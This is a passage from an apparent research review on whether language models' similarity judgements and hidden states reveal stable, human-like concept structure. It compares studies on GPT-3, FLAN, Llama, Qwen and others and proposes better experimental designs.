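The division between tools and reptiles could explain much of this agreement. If it accounts for a share s of the spread in both maps and nothing else matches, r² is about s². Shares of 98%, 92% and 85% would be enough to produce the three human figures. Suresh and colleagues note that the human maps strongly separate living from non-living things and show comparatively little structure within each group, although the feature map shows subtypes such as snakes. They report coherence only for all 30 concepts together, so it is unclear how well the three tasks agree on distinctions within a group, such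 as whether a chisel is more like a saw or a screwdriver.

The human figures also describe groups. No participant did more than one task, and each map combines answers from many people, which averages out personal quirks and careless answers. The figures don't show whether one person's three maps would agree this well, which is arguably more relevant to a comparison with a single model.

### The same tasks in GPT-3 and FLAN

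GPT-3 listed and verified features, answered the same 3,600 triplets as the people, and rated the same 435 pairs. This table shows the squared Procrustes correlation between each of its maps and each human map:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

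GPT-3's features and triplets both match people well, but its ratings match poorly, scoring 0.14. That is close to chance, because rotating one map to fit another always produces some match. Two unrelated random maps of 30 points in three dimensions would score about 0.07.

Comparing GPT-3's maps with each other gives a similar result. The rating map accounted for less than half of the variance in the feature map and in the triplet map, while the feature and triplet maps shared 72% of their variance. People's triplet and rating maps shared as much, so GPT-3's incoherence comes mostly from the rating task.

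Suresh and colleagues also tested two of Google's open models, FLAN-T5 XXL and FLAN-UL2, on triplets and ratings. The ratings from FLAN-T5 XXL did not even separate living from non-living things, and when a sample triplet asked whether an alligator or a spanner is more similar to a shovel, both models chose the alligator. Models that fail this badly may have incoherent concepts, or may simply be unable to do the task.

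When Suresh and colleagues had some of the models reason step by step before answering, those models' maps became more like the human ones. Coherence within a model rose for only some of them and never reached the human level.

### The inference to a missing core

Suresh and colleagues attribute the difference to how people and language models represent meaning. Models of human semantic memory often assume a common conceptual "core" that guides behaviour in many tasks and is fairly stable across contexts. A language model computes its representation of each word partly from the surrounding words, so it is unclear whether a word has any meaning in the model outside a context. They suggest the model may therefore have no coherent core and organise its concepts differently whenever the instructions change.

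A low correlation between tasks is evidence that a model's concept structure differs between them only if measurement error doesn't explain it. Suresh and colleagues report high reliability for people, 0.81 for features and 0.98 for ratings, but give no reliability for GPT-3. They describe only one pass through the 435 pairs for GPT-3, whereas ten people rated each pair. If GPT-3's feature matrix had a reliability of 0.9 and its rating matrix 0.5, the two would share only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of their variance, also "less than half", even if they measured exactly the same structure.

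The published figures allow a rough test of this explanation. If GPT-3's ratings were just human ratings plus random error, the error would reduce their match with all three human maps by about the same factor. The 0.51 match with human ratings implies a factor of about 0.52. Since human ratings match human features at 0.84 and human triplets at 0.72, GPT-3's ratings should match them at about 0.44 and 0.37, but the actual figures are 0.32 and 0.14. With only 30 concepts, these estimates are uncertain, but random error alone probably doesn't account for the triplet figure.

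Something systematic probably went wrong in the rating task, but the problem may not lie in GPT-3's concepts. The questions differed, since the triplet prompt used the phrase "similar in meaning" and the rating prompt only "how similar". The rating task also required GPT-3 to turn its judgement into a number. If it gave most pairs the same number, the map would be nearly arbitrary, because 30 equally distant items don't fit into three dimensions and small irregularities would determine their positions.

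Suresh and colleagues mention two further limits. Coherence might differ with a larger set of concepts. People can also draw on sight, touch and hearing, so it would not be surprising if their concepts were more coherent than those of a model trained on text.

It is unclear whether newer models would show the same incoherence. GPT-3 is several generations old, and later models are much better at the task it failed. Ogg and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings matched people's much better than GPT-3.5's did. But they used only ratings, so we can't tell from their study whether GPT-4o's triplet choices would give the same matrix. Schiekiera and colleagues collected two kinds of answers from each of eight newer models, but their aim was to compare each kind with the models' hidden states.

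### Convergence across contexts

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) seems to contradict the claim that language models lack a stable core. In its experiments, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, did a reverse dictionary task. The prompt listed some descriptions, each followed by the right word, and ended with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", for which the model had to supply the word.

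The experimenters varied the number of examples from 1 to 120, drawn at random from the objects in the THINGS database. For each context, they built a similarity matrix from the model's hidden representations of all the described concepts. The matrix from one example correlated at 0.800 with the matrix from 120 examples, and the matrix from 24 examples correlated with it at 0.970. Accuracy also rose, from 79.5% with one example to 89.5% with 24. The experimenters conclude that the model's representations converge on a "context-independent" structure.

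They also tested whether the examples affect how the model interprets a description by including one misleading example, which paired that description with a random letter, string or word. When this was the only example, the model copied the random answer. As they added correct examples of other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word. Its answers therefore depended on context, even though the relations among the concepts became stable.

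This is good evidence that once there are enough examples, the choice of examples hardly affects those relations. But every context posed the same task, so the study doesn't test whether the relations hold across tasks, as Suresh and colleagues did. Part of the agreement could also come from the wording. If a concept has the same description in every context, the model always processes the same final words, and that alone would make the matrices similar.

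The two studies are compatible. A model could have one stable structure for naming described objects and still give erratic similarity ratings. The examples may also have helped by making the task clear. Without examples, a request for a number from 1 to 7 doesn't specify what "similar" means or how alike two things must be to get a 5.

### What a model takes "similar" to mean

In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested how much similarity judgments depend on the meaning of "similar". They used 46 roughly spherical objects, 25 man-made and 21 fruits or vegetables, with a similar range of sizes in both groups. A yoga ball and a pumpkin, for example, are close in size but different in kind. People had judged triplets of the objects either by size or by kind, which gave a human similarity map for each.

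Three open models then judged 2,500 triplets under each of three prompts. One asked which object was more similar "in terms of SIZE", one asked about "the KIND of thing it is", and a neutral one just asked which was "most similar". This table shows the (unsquared) Procrustes correlations with the human maps:

| Model | Neutral prompt, human kind map | Kind prompt, human kind map | Neutral prompt, human size map | Size prompt, human size map |
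|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.34 |

Under the neutral prompt, all three models' similarity judgements were closer to people's judgements of kind than of size. By default, the models seem to judge similarity mostly by kind. People may do the same, but the study includes no human judgements from a neutral question.

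A matrix from the neutral prompt therefore describes a model's concepts under one reading of the question. The same applies to people, whose two maps also differ because the questions differ. Suresh and colleagues would presumably not conclude from this that people lack a conceptual core, so if a model's matrix changes when the prompt is reworded, that is weak evidence that the model lacks one.

Instructions don't always work, either. The last column shows that Qwen-2.5 matched people's size map less well when asked about size than under the neutral prompt. Studdiford and colleagues tested the models with only one ordering of the items, so a preference for the first or second option may have affected some of these figures.

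### Assigned names and political personas

When Ogg and colleagues removed the assigned surnames and titles, the match with people improved for GPT-4 (from 0.696 to 0.708), GPT-4o-mini (from 0.736 to 0.746), GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. The results for images were mixed.

Agreement with people is a poor measure of how much a matrix has changed, though. If matrices A and B correlate with the human matrix at a and b, their correlation with each other can lie anywhere between

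ab − √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) ) and ab + √( (1 − a²)(1 − b²) )

GPT-4o's matrices correlated with people's at 0.740 with the names and 0.758 without them. Given those two figures, the correlation between its own two matrices could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.00, so they could be almost unrelated. Measuring the effect of the names requires correlating the two matrices with each other. Similarly, temperature hardly affected GPT-4's correlation with people, but that alone doesn't show that its matrix stayed the same.

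Being called Ms. Olson has no obvious bearing on how similar a cow is to a goat, but political identity has a much clearer connection to some concepts. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) instructed Llama 3.1 8B to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican". Their matrices come from the model's hidden states rather than its answers.

The items were 33 opposites, such as good–bad and soft–hard. Each is represented by a direction in the model's hidden states, calculated from ten pairs of opposite words. The cosine between two directions measures how closely the model associates them, and is positive if, for example, "liberal" is associated with "good". The cosines form a 33 × 33 similarity matrix for each persona, with 528 distinct pairs.

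The liberal–conservative direction changed the most. Its cosine with good–bad was 0.39 under the liberal persona, −0.47 under the conservative one, and near zero with no system prompt. "Collective" was associated with "strong" at 0.35 under the liberal persona and hardly at all under the conservative one. Most relations changed much less, and "lawyer" stayed close to "attorney" throughout. An overall correlation between the two matrices could therefore be high despite the few large changes.

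Kozlowski and colleagues therefore subtracted one persona's matrix from the other's and checked whether other models showed the same differences. Across eight models, the difference matrices correlated at 0.84 on average. This is good evidence that the changes are not random, because random errors in one model would not recur in another. The differences also correlated at 0.64 on average with the differences between word vectors trained on liberal texts and word vectors trained on conservative texts.

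Differences between the personas were about twice as large at the last token as when the researchers averaged over all the tokens after the system prompt. It is debatable whether the model's concepts changed, since an actor playing a conservative also makes different associations without changing their mind.

### Words and images

Ogg and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same objects as words and as pictures. One set of pictures showed cropped objects on a grey background, and the other had more natural photographs from THINGS. For the 55 objects in both sets, GPT-4o's ratings of words correlated at 0.478 with its ratings of the cropped pictures and at 0.527 with its ratings of the natural photographs.

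The equivalent human figure is 0.729, between eight people's word ratings and a matrix based on many other people's odd-one-out choices among photographs. The two human datasets differ in task, participants and modality, yet they agree more closely than GPT-4o's own matrices do on a single task.

Random error can explain little of the discrepancy, unlike in GPT-3's case. GPT-4o's runs on images had intraclass correlations of 0.44 to 0.50. Even if each average included only eight runs, its reliability would be at least 0.86, and correcting for random error would raise the correlation from 0.527 to only about 0.57.

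One possible explanation is that a photograph shows a particular object, such as a brown cow in a field, and a model asked how related two images are may give weight to colour and background. However, people also made their odd-one-out choices from photographs, and GPT-4o's ratings of words matched those choices better (0.686) than its ratings of the photographs did (0.606).

Ogg and colleagues then had each model describe the pictures and rate its descriptions instead of the pictures. For the natural photographs, this raised the correlation with the word ratings from 0.527 to 0.558 for GPT-4o and from 0.483 to 0.619 for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions it rated, so it must have recognised more in the pictures than it used when comparing them directly. Part of the difference between its word and image matrices therefore comes from how it compares the pictures.

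### Fine-tuning and safety training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of how strongly they experience a concept through six senses and five kinds of bodily action.

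They made three versions. One learned from ratings of 2,358 English words on all 11 features, one from ratings of 2,358 Dutch words on the six sensory features, and one from 800 multiple-choice questions about sensory knowledge. Each version then rated 1,572 new words, and Wu and colleagues computed distances between the words from these ratings. The table shows the Spearman correlation with the human matrix:

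| Version | English words, 11 features | Dutch words, 6 features |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o-mini | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Tuned on English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Tuned on Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

Training in one language clearly helped in the other. The study doesn't report how well the English and Dutch matrices from the same version agree, which would show directly how much the language of the prompt matters.

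Wu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the model's semantic space. They measured how closely the model's ratings of each word matched people's, before and after fine-tuning on English. The two sets of scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.047), so how well the original model rated a word barely predicted how well the tuned model rated it. If fine-tuning had improved the ratings of all words equally, the words would have kept the same order.

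This could also happen if the model only learned to use the scale. Suppose the original model answers 4 whenever it is asked how strongly people experience something by seeing it. Its ratings will be right for words that people rate at 4 and far off for words they rate at 1. After training, small random errors determine which words it rates most accurately, so the original ranking of words by accuracy disappears even though the information the model encodes about them hasn't changed.

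The original model did have a problem of this kind with vision. When it rated how visual the English words were, its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, though GPT-4o-mini probably knows that a rainbow is more visual than a melody. The same release of GPT-4o-mini produced the 0.736 correlation with people's relatedness ratings in Ogg and colleagues' study. The two tasks used different words and different human data, but the contrast suggests that the 0.192 reflects the questions more than a lack of human-like concepts.

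Wu and colleagues standardised the ratings before computing distances, which should remove differences in the average and spread of a model's ratings. But standardising can't add distinctions between the hundreds of words that the original model gave the same rating.

Two further results partly separate these explanations. The version trained on multiple-choice questions improved only slightly on the rating task, which would be expected if much of the other versions' improvement came from practice with ratings. The version trained on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on bodily actions, from 0.105 to 0.345, although its training included no ratings of them. It may have learned something about how senses and actions are related, or just how to give graded answers. A better test would be to ask the tuned model which of two things sounds more like thunder. If tuning also made those choices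 more like people's, the model's use of the rating scale could not be the reason.

Companies also train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, often by rewarding answers that people or another model prefer. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2024) compared models that had this training with versions that had only learned to follow instructions. Each model simulated a population of individuals, and the study related the variation within each individual to the variation across the population. The models with the extra training generally showed less conceptual diversity, and no model showed as much as people do.

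This result covers only the spread of a model's answers. Two versions of a model could have very different spreads but the same average matrix. To find out whether safety training changes which concepts a model treats as alike, researchers would have to collect repeated matrices from the same model before and after that training.

### Designing a comparison of conditions

Suppose a model rates three pairs, and the ratings change when the experimenter changes the prompt or trains the model further. The table shows three made-up ways in which this could happen:

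| Pair | Before | Different use of the scale | Different reading of "similar" | Different concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 90 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| dog–leash | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| dog–hammer | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |

In the first case, the model has moved its ratings towards the middle but kept the pairs in the same order. This doesn't affect a rank correlation unless the model now gives many pairs the same rating, and triplet choices don't use a rating scale. In the second case, the model has stopped counting things that merely go together as similar. The experimenter can test for this by specifying the dimension of similarity, as Studdiford and colleagues did with size and kind. If the two conditions agree once the question says "the same kind of thing", only the model's reading of the question changed.

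In the third case, the model no longer treats wolves as close to dogs, which should also change its triplet judgements and the features it lists for a wolf. If only the ratings change, a change in the concept is the least likely of the three explanations.

The experimenter has to show that the matrix changed before explaining why. Zhou (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment Deciphered*, had language models act as a senior cognitive scientist while answering questions about cognitive biases. Zhou reports a "modest but detectable" reorganisation of the models' response patterns towards human ones, but doesn't give the before-and-after RSA correlations. The models ran at a temperature of 0.9, so it is hard to tell such a change from ordinary variation without repeated runs in each condition.

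A sound comparison of two conditions, A and B, could go as follows:

1. Choose several wordings of the question and use the same ones in both conditions. Vary the order of the items and options.
2. Collect two independent sets of answers in each condition, which gives the matrices A₁, A₂, B₁ and B₂.
3. Correlate A₁ with A₂ and B₁ with B₂ to get the reliability of each condition, then correlate matrices across the conditions and correct for noise.
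4. Repeat step 3 for the pairs within each category.
5. Put the ratings on a common scale, then compute the differences A₁ − B₁ and A₂ − B₂ for every pair and correlate the two sets of differences.
6. Repeat everything with a second elicitation task.

Suppose the reliabilities are 0.92 and 0.88 and the correlation between conditions is 0.72. The corrected correlation is 0.72/√(0.92 × 0.88) = 0.80, so the stable parts of the two matrices share 64% of their variance and the conditions do differ. If the correlation between conditions had been 0.90, there would be no sign of a difference.

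Step 5 identifies the pairs that moved. If the changes are just random error, the two sets of differences will be unrelated, because each comes from separate answers. If they correlate well, the pairs with large differences in both sets are the ones to examine. Kozlowski and colleagues used the same logic with different models in place of repeated runs. The ratings need to be on a common scale, because otherwise the first case in the table would produce differences of +20, +10 and −10 every time. One way is to fit a smooth rising curve that predicts the B ratings from the A ratings, then look only at the pairs that lie off the curve.

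The number of queries is manageable for a small set of concepts. For the 30 tools and reptiles, one round takes 435 ratings, 3,600 triplets and 17,400 feature verifications, or 21,435 queries in total. Two conditions, four wordings and two repetitions bring the total to about 343,000, roughly three times as many as Ogg and colleagues put to each GPT model in their main word experiment.

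## Whether the answers reflect the model's internal representations

The fifth premise is that the model's answers reflect its hidden states. A model could give the same similarity matrix under every task and wording while its hidden states relate the concepts quite differently. Psychologists can test the equivalent premise in people only roughly, as Mur and colleagues did by comparing similarity judgements with brain scans. In an open model, a researcher can record the hidden state for any word at any layer, without measurement noise, and compare these states with the model's answers.

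Testing whether a model's answers reflect its internal representations requires answers and activations from the same model. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) instead compared a model's activations with human personality ratings, so their high correlation (0.77) isn't evidence either way.

### Five thousand nouns in eight models

Schiekiera and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. They ran over 17.5 million trials of forced-choice and free-association tasks, which produced two behavioural matrices per model for the same 5,000 nouns. They then computed a similarity matrix from the hidden states at each layer of each model.

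A hidden state belongs to a word in a particular text, so they had to choose the text. They tried four options:

- 50 sentences from web pages that contain the word, averaging the 50 hidden states
- the question "What is the meaning of the word" followed by the word
- the instructions for the forced-choice task, without the candidates
- the instructions for the free-association task

The average hidden state of all the nouns was subtracted from each noun's hidden state before cosines were computed. Hidden states tend to point in nearly the same direction, which masks the differences between words. Suppose the hidden state for "cat" is (10, 1) and the one for "hammer" is (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98. If the average state is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

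For each layer, they correlated the hidden-state matrix with five reference matrices over a random sample of 500,000 word pairs. Two references came from the model's own answers. Two came from older systems, BERT and FastText, a set of word vectors similar to GloVe. The fifth was a "cross-model consensus", the average of the hidden-state similarities from all layers of the other seven models. The table shows mean correlations across models and layers:

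| Reference matrix | All four texts | Web sentences | Other three texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the other models | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.79–0.80 |
| Own forced choices | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.43–0.46 |
| FastText | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Own free associations | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.18–0.20 |
| BERT | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

A model's forced choices carry information about its hidden states, and much more than word vectors from an unrelated system do. Schiekiera and colleagues say the choices recover about 58% of the consensus's alignment, which is the ratio of 0.43 to 0.74. The comparison is less favourable when expressed as variance, at 18% against 55%. The match also varies a lot between models, from 0.55 for gemma-2-9b with the forced-choice instructions to 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B with the web sentences.

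A correlation of 0.43 doesn't necessarily mean that the answers misrepresent the model's concepts. Hidden states also hold information that should have no effect on a similarity judgement, such as how a word is spelled or which words are likely to come next. The behavioural matrix is also noisy, because it depends on how the shuffle grouped the candidates. Schiekiera and colleagues don't report how well matrices from two different shuffles agree. If those matrices correlated at 0.6, correcting for that noise would raise 0.43 to 0.43/√0.6 = 0.56.

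### Why forced choice matches better than free association

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tasks to the much sparser counts from free association. If a model answers "bark" for dog and "howl" for wolf, these answers add nothing to the measured similarity of dog and wolf, even though "bark" and "howl" are related.

In one check, they compressed each count matrix into a few hundred dimensions, which puts responses that occur with similar cues, such as "bark" and "howl", close together. This improved the match for free association and hardly changed it for forced choice, as we would expect if sparse counts were the problem.

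The gap also depends on the kind of noun. It was about 0.3 for words about thoughts, attributes and feelings, 0.15 for animals and plants, and 0.10 for food. Perhaps the names of related animals share more concrete associates, such as "tail", than related abstract nouns do.

However, the two tasks differ in more than density, since only forced choice requires the model to judge similarity. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could randomly delete forced choices until about 22 remain per cue, matching the number of different responses per cue in free association. If the correlation then fell from 0.43 to around 0.18, density would be enough to explain the gap.

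### Choosing the text and the layer

The text around a word affects which layers match the answers best. The match with forced choice peaked about 30% of the way through the network with the three short prompts and about 72% with the web sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over many sentences mixes a word's senses and topics and so dilutes the information about the word itself.

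Any prompt that directs attention to the single word seems to help. The forced-choice answers correlated at 0.46 with hidden states under both the forced-choice and the free-association instructions, which does not support the idea that task instructions work well because they put the model into the state it uses for the task. The matches with FastText, BERT and the consensus also improved with the short prompts.

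It is therefore hard to say which matrix should count as the model's internal one. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so four texts give 128 hidden-state matrices. Reporting only the one that best matches the answers would exaggerate the agreement. The averages in the table avoid this problem, but they include layers that may have little to do with word meaning.

### What the consensus baseline implies

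The consensus matrix contains no data from the model under test, yet it matches that model's hidden states much better than the model's own answers do. So a match between answers and hidden states could come from relations that nearly every language model learns, such as the similarity between dogs and wolves. If so, the answers reveal something about language models in general but little about this one.

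To measure what the answers add, Schiekiera and colleagues predicted hidden-state similarities with ridge regression, a form of regression that keeps the weights small. They set aside 1,000 of the nouns and fitted the regression on pairs of the other 4,000. They then predicted all 499,500 pairs among the held-out nouns, so no word in a test pair had occurred in training. The average share of variance explained (R²) was:

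- 0.569 with FastText, BERT and the consensus as predictors
- 0.022 more after adding forced choice
- 0.002 more after adding free association instead
- 0.587 with both behavioural predictors, a gain of 0.018

Using both tasks together gives a smaller gain than using forced choice alone. The appendix repeats these figures without explaining the difference. It may not be an error, because adding a predictor with little information can make predictions for new words slightly worse. In each case, a model's answers add about two percentage points.

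Forced choice by itself accounts for about 18% of the variance in hidden-state similarity, but the baselines already account for nearly nine tenths of that 18%. Adding forced choice to the baselines gave a larger gain in some cases, reaching 0.159 for gemma-2-9b with the web sentences, where the consensus is a weaker predictor.

In another analysis, Schiekiera and colleagues described each noun by its behavioural similarities to 1,000 reference nouns and trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced the description. On new nouns it was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, where guessing gives 12.5%. These results do not by themselves show that much of the structure is model-specific, because small, consistent differences across 1,000 similarities are enough to identify a model. The differences may also come from response habits.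 A model that picks the same few candidates for many cues will have higher similarities overall, whatever its concepts are like.

### Nearest neighbours

To check the closest words separately, Schiekiera and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap. For each word, they took its k closest words in the hidden-state matrix and its k closest in a reference matrix, and computed the share that the two lists have in common:

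overlap = (number of words in both lists) / k

At k = 5, forced choice had an average overlap of 0.20 with the hidden states, or one neighbour in five, far above the 0.001 (5/4,999) expected by chance. But free association reached 0.18, BERT 0.16 and FastText 0.15, so the large advantage of forced choice in the correlations nearly disappears for the closest neighbours. These are also the words that free association is best at finding. The consensus reached 0.51.

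At k = 200, the overlap was 0.29 for forced choice, 0.21 for FastText and 0.56 for the consensus. Part of the increase is due to chance, because guessing now gives 0.04. A researcher who wants to know which few words are nearest to "dog" in a model's hidden states would learn only a little more from the model's choices than from FastText.

### Where answers and representations part

Linhardt and colleagues compared the hidden states and answers of language models with human judgements. They used 2,539 triplets of words, each judged at least 17 times by people, and counted how often a model matched the human majority. An average person matches it 82% of the time.

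The models were 32 open ones with up to 9 billion weights, 17 of them only pretrained and 15 instruction-tuned. To get a choice from the activations, Linhardt and colleagues gave the model each word alone and took the option whose activation vector had the higher cosine similarity to the anchor's. They did this at many points in the network and reported the best one. To get an answer, they asked the instruction-tuned models which word was closer in meaning. The table shows the share of triplets on which some of these models sided with the majority:

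| Instruction-tuned model | Activations | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The smallest models answer no better than chance, although their activations match people as well as those of models ten times their size. Invalid answers count as wrong, but they made up at most 7% of any model's answers in the table. So a small model can represent human-like relations between words without being able to use them in its answers.

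In the larger models, the two scores are nearly equal. That doesn't establish that the answers reflect the activations, because Linhardt and colleagues compared each with people, not with each other. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the answers and the activations each disagree with people on about 21% of the triplets. They always agree with each other if these are the same triplets, but agree on only about 58% of all triplets if the two sets don't overlap.

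Choosing the best point in the network also slightly inflates the activations' score. Linhardt and colleagues took three measurements in each of Qwen-2.5 7B's 28 layers, giving 84 scores. With about 2,500 triplets, each score has a standard error of about 0.008, so the highest could be 0.01 or 0.02 too high by chance. This can't explain a gap of 0.36, but it makes the differences of 0.01 in the table uninformative.

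The layer with the highest agreement differed between models. In OpenELM-1.1B, agreement rose almost steadily until the last third of the network, while in Gemma-2 2B it had two separate peaks. Agreement fluctuated more from layer to layer for the outputs of the attention blocks, which combine information from different words, than for the running total that each layer adds to. These results give no general rule for picking a layer in a new model.

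Instruction tuning raised the agreement of the activations from 0.66 to 0.79 for Qwen-2.5 7B and from 0.59 to 0.78 for Minitron-4B, but hardly raised it for Llama. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that tuning brought the internal representations of some models closer to people's. However, they gave the pretrained models only the bare word and the tuned models the word inside a chat template. Schiekiera and colleagues found that the surrounding text made a large difference, so the template may account for some of the improvement.

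When the activations didn't match a clear human majority, they were often closer to a word for the same type of thing, such as "rat" for "cat", than to a word for something that goes with it, such as "meow". For the anchor "dryer", people chose "lint", but the pretrained models' activations were closer to "dishwasher". These few examples can't establish a general difference.

The activations were also poor at predicting how divided people were. We might expect a split vote when the two options are almost equally close to the anchor, but the correlation between the margin of the human vote and how clearly the activations favoured one option was below 0.4 for every model.

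Linhardt and colleagues suggest that a model's answers may agree with people at most about as often as its representations do. Their appendix includes a counterexample, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. Its activations for single words matched the majority human choice on 71% of triplets, while its answers matched on 80%. The model may compute the similarity while writing its reasoning, in which case the activations for the isolated words needn't contain it. The base model's training on mathematics could also contribute to the difference. If this pattern is common among reasoning models, a behavioural matrix from one of them may be poor evidence of how it represents each word on its own.

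### Behavioural matrices as a readout of closed models

Schiekiera and colleagues propose using forced choice to estimate the similarities between a model's internal representations when its activations are not public, and they have checked the method against hidden states in open models. Ku and colleagues make a comparable case for similarity judgements in general.

At the price per question that Ogg and colleagues paid for GPT-4o, the 1.565 million questions would cost about $260. The forced-choice prompts are longer, so the actual cost would be higher, but a university laboratory could still afford it.

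A more serious difficulty is that the consensus is a better estimate, and anyone can compute it from open models without querying the closed one. If closed models resemble open ones as closely as the open ones resemble each other, the consensus would correlate with the closed models' hidden states at 0.7 or 0.8, and the forced choices would add little. If closed models are very different, the consensus may fail, but the readout would also have weak support, because it was validated on eight open models of 7 to 14 billion weights.

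Companies also train chatbots to avoid certain answers. Ku and colleagues warn that a model's responses after this training may not accurately reflect its internal representations, and they recommend indirect tasks. In one study they describe, GPT-4 gave a cautious reply when asked directly whether women are poor at management. But when asked to assign words to "Julia" or "Ben", it often linked Julia with "home" and "wedding" and Ben with "office" and "salary".

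Ku and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence of an internal association that the training conceals. But both results are behavioural, and outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4's activations to see which result matches them more closely. The two results are also compatible, since a model can reproduce a stereotype about names without rating women as bad managers. This kind of training probably matters much less for words like "hammer" and "saw".

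The readout looks more useful for detecting changes in a model, which does not require the matrix to match the hidden states. If forced-choice profiles can identify which of eight models produced them almost perfectly, they may also show that a company has replaced the model behind a product, or that an update has changed how the model relates certain words.

### Changing the activations

Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the model uses the measured activations when it answers. Ku et al. and Schiekiera et al. both call for causal tests, in which the experimenter changes an activation and observes the effect. Researchers have started running such tests in tasks that resemble similarity judgements.

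In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" For each day of the week, they took all the questions with that answer and averaged the model's activations and, separately, the probabilities it gave to the seven days. Each set of averages formed a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other.

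To compare two sets of probabilities p and q, they used the Hellinger distance,

d(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with nothing in common. They fitted a curve through the averages in each space and measured distances along it. They repeated this with months, letters and people's ages:

| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance between activations |
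|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The figures are correlations with distances along the curve of output probabilities. Those in the first column are partly a product of the method, because distances along any two curves that pass through the letters in alphabetical order at roughly even spacing will correlate almost perfectly, whatever the curves' shapes. The activations also come from layer 28 of 32, by which point the model has probably computed most of its answer.

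Wurgaft and colleagues found stronger evidence by replacing the model's activation with points along the curve from one day to another. As they moved from Monday towards Thursday, the model's preferred answer changed to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. When they moved in a straight line instead, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days and sometimes went to unrelated words. They also searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural order, and these followed the activation curve. So in these tasks, the arrangement of the activations shapes the answers.

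The second column of the table is also relevant to the correlation of 0.43 for forced choice. Schiekiera and colleagues used cosines, which, like straight-line distances, ignore any curve the activations lie on. If the hidden states for nouns also lie on a curve, cosines may understate how closely those states match the answers. But they may not lie on one, because the 5,000 nouns have no obvious order like that of weekdays or letters.

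Two other studies intervene on related behaviour, but neither concerns a matrix of similarity judgements. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) describes interventions at each layer on weekday and clock problems, along with correlations between hidden-state distances and differences in the model's predictions. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), the experimenters pushed hidden states along directions for factors such as factuality and measured the change in the model's acceptability rating for a sentence. They used the probability-weighted average of the possible ratings, which can register shifts too small to change the number the model writes.

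Studdiford and colleagues came closer to testing the fifth premise in their study of 46 round objects. They tried to get the models to judge by size or by kind, either by rewording the prompt or by changing the models' activations, and rewording the prompt worked better. This tests whether an intervention can move a whole matrix towards a human one. A full test of the premise would also use the hidden states to predict which cells of the matrix should change.

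With the same objects, it could go like this:

1. Find a direction in the hidden states that separates large objects from small ones.
2. Whenever the model reads "pumpkin", move that word's hidden state a fixed amount towards "small".
3. Recompute the hidden-state similarities, which gives a predicted change for each of the pumpkin's 45 pairs. It should move away from the yoga ball, for example.
4. Collect the model's similarity ratings with and without the change, and correlate the observed changes with the predicted ones.
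5. Repeat the test with a random direction of the same length.

The other 990 pairs don't involve the pumpkin, so their ratings should stay the same. If the ratings of the predicted pairs change and a random direction has no such effect, the ratings depend on that part of the hidden state. If no ratings change, the direction may carry information about size that the model doesn't use to rate similarity, even if the two matrices correlate well.
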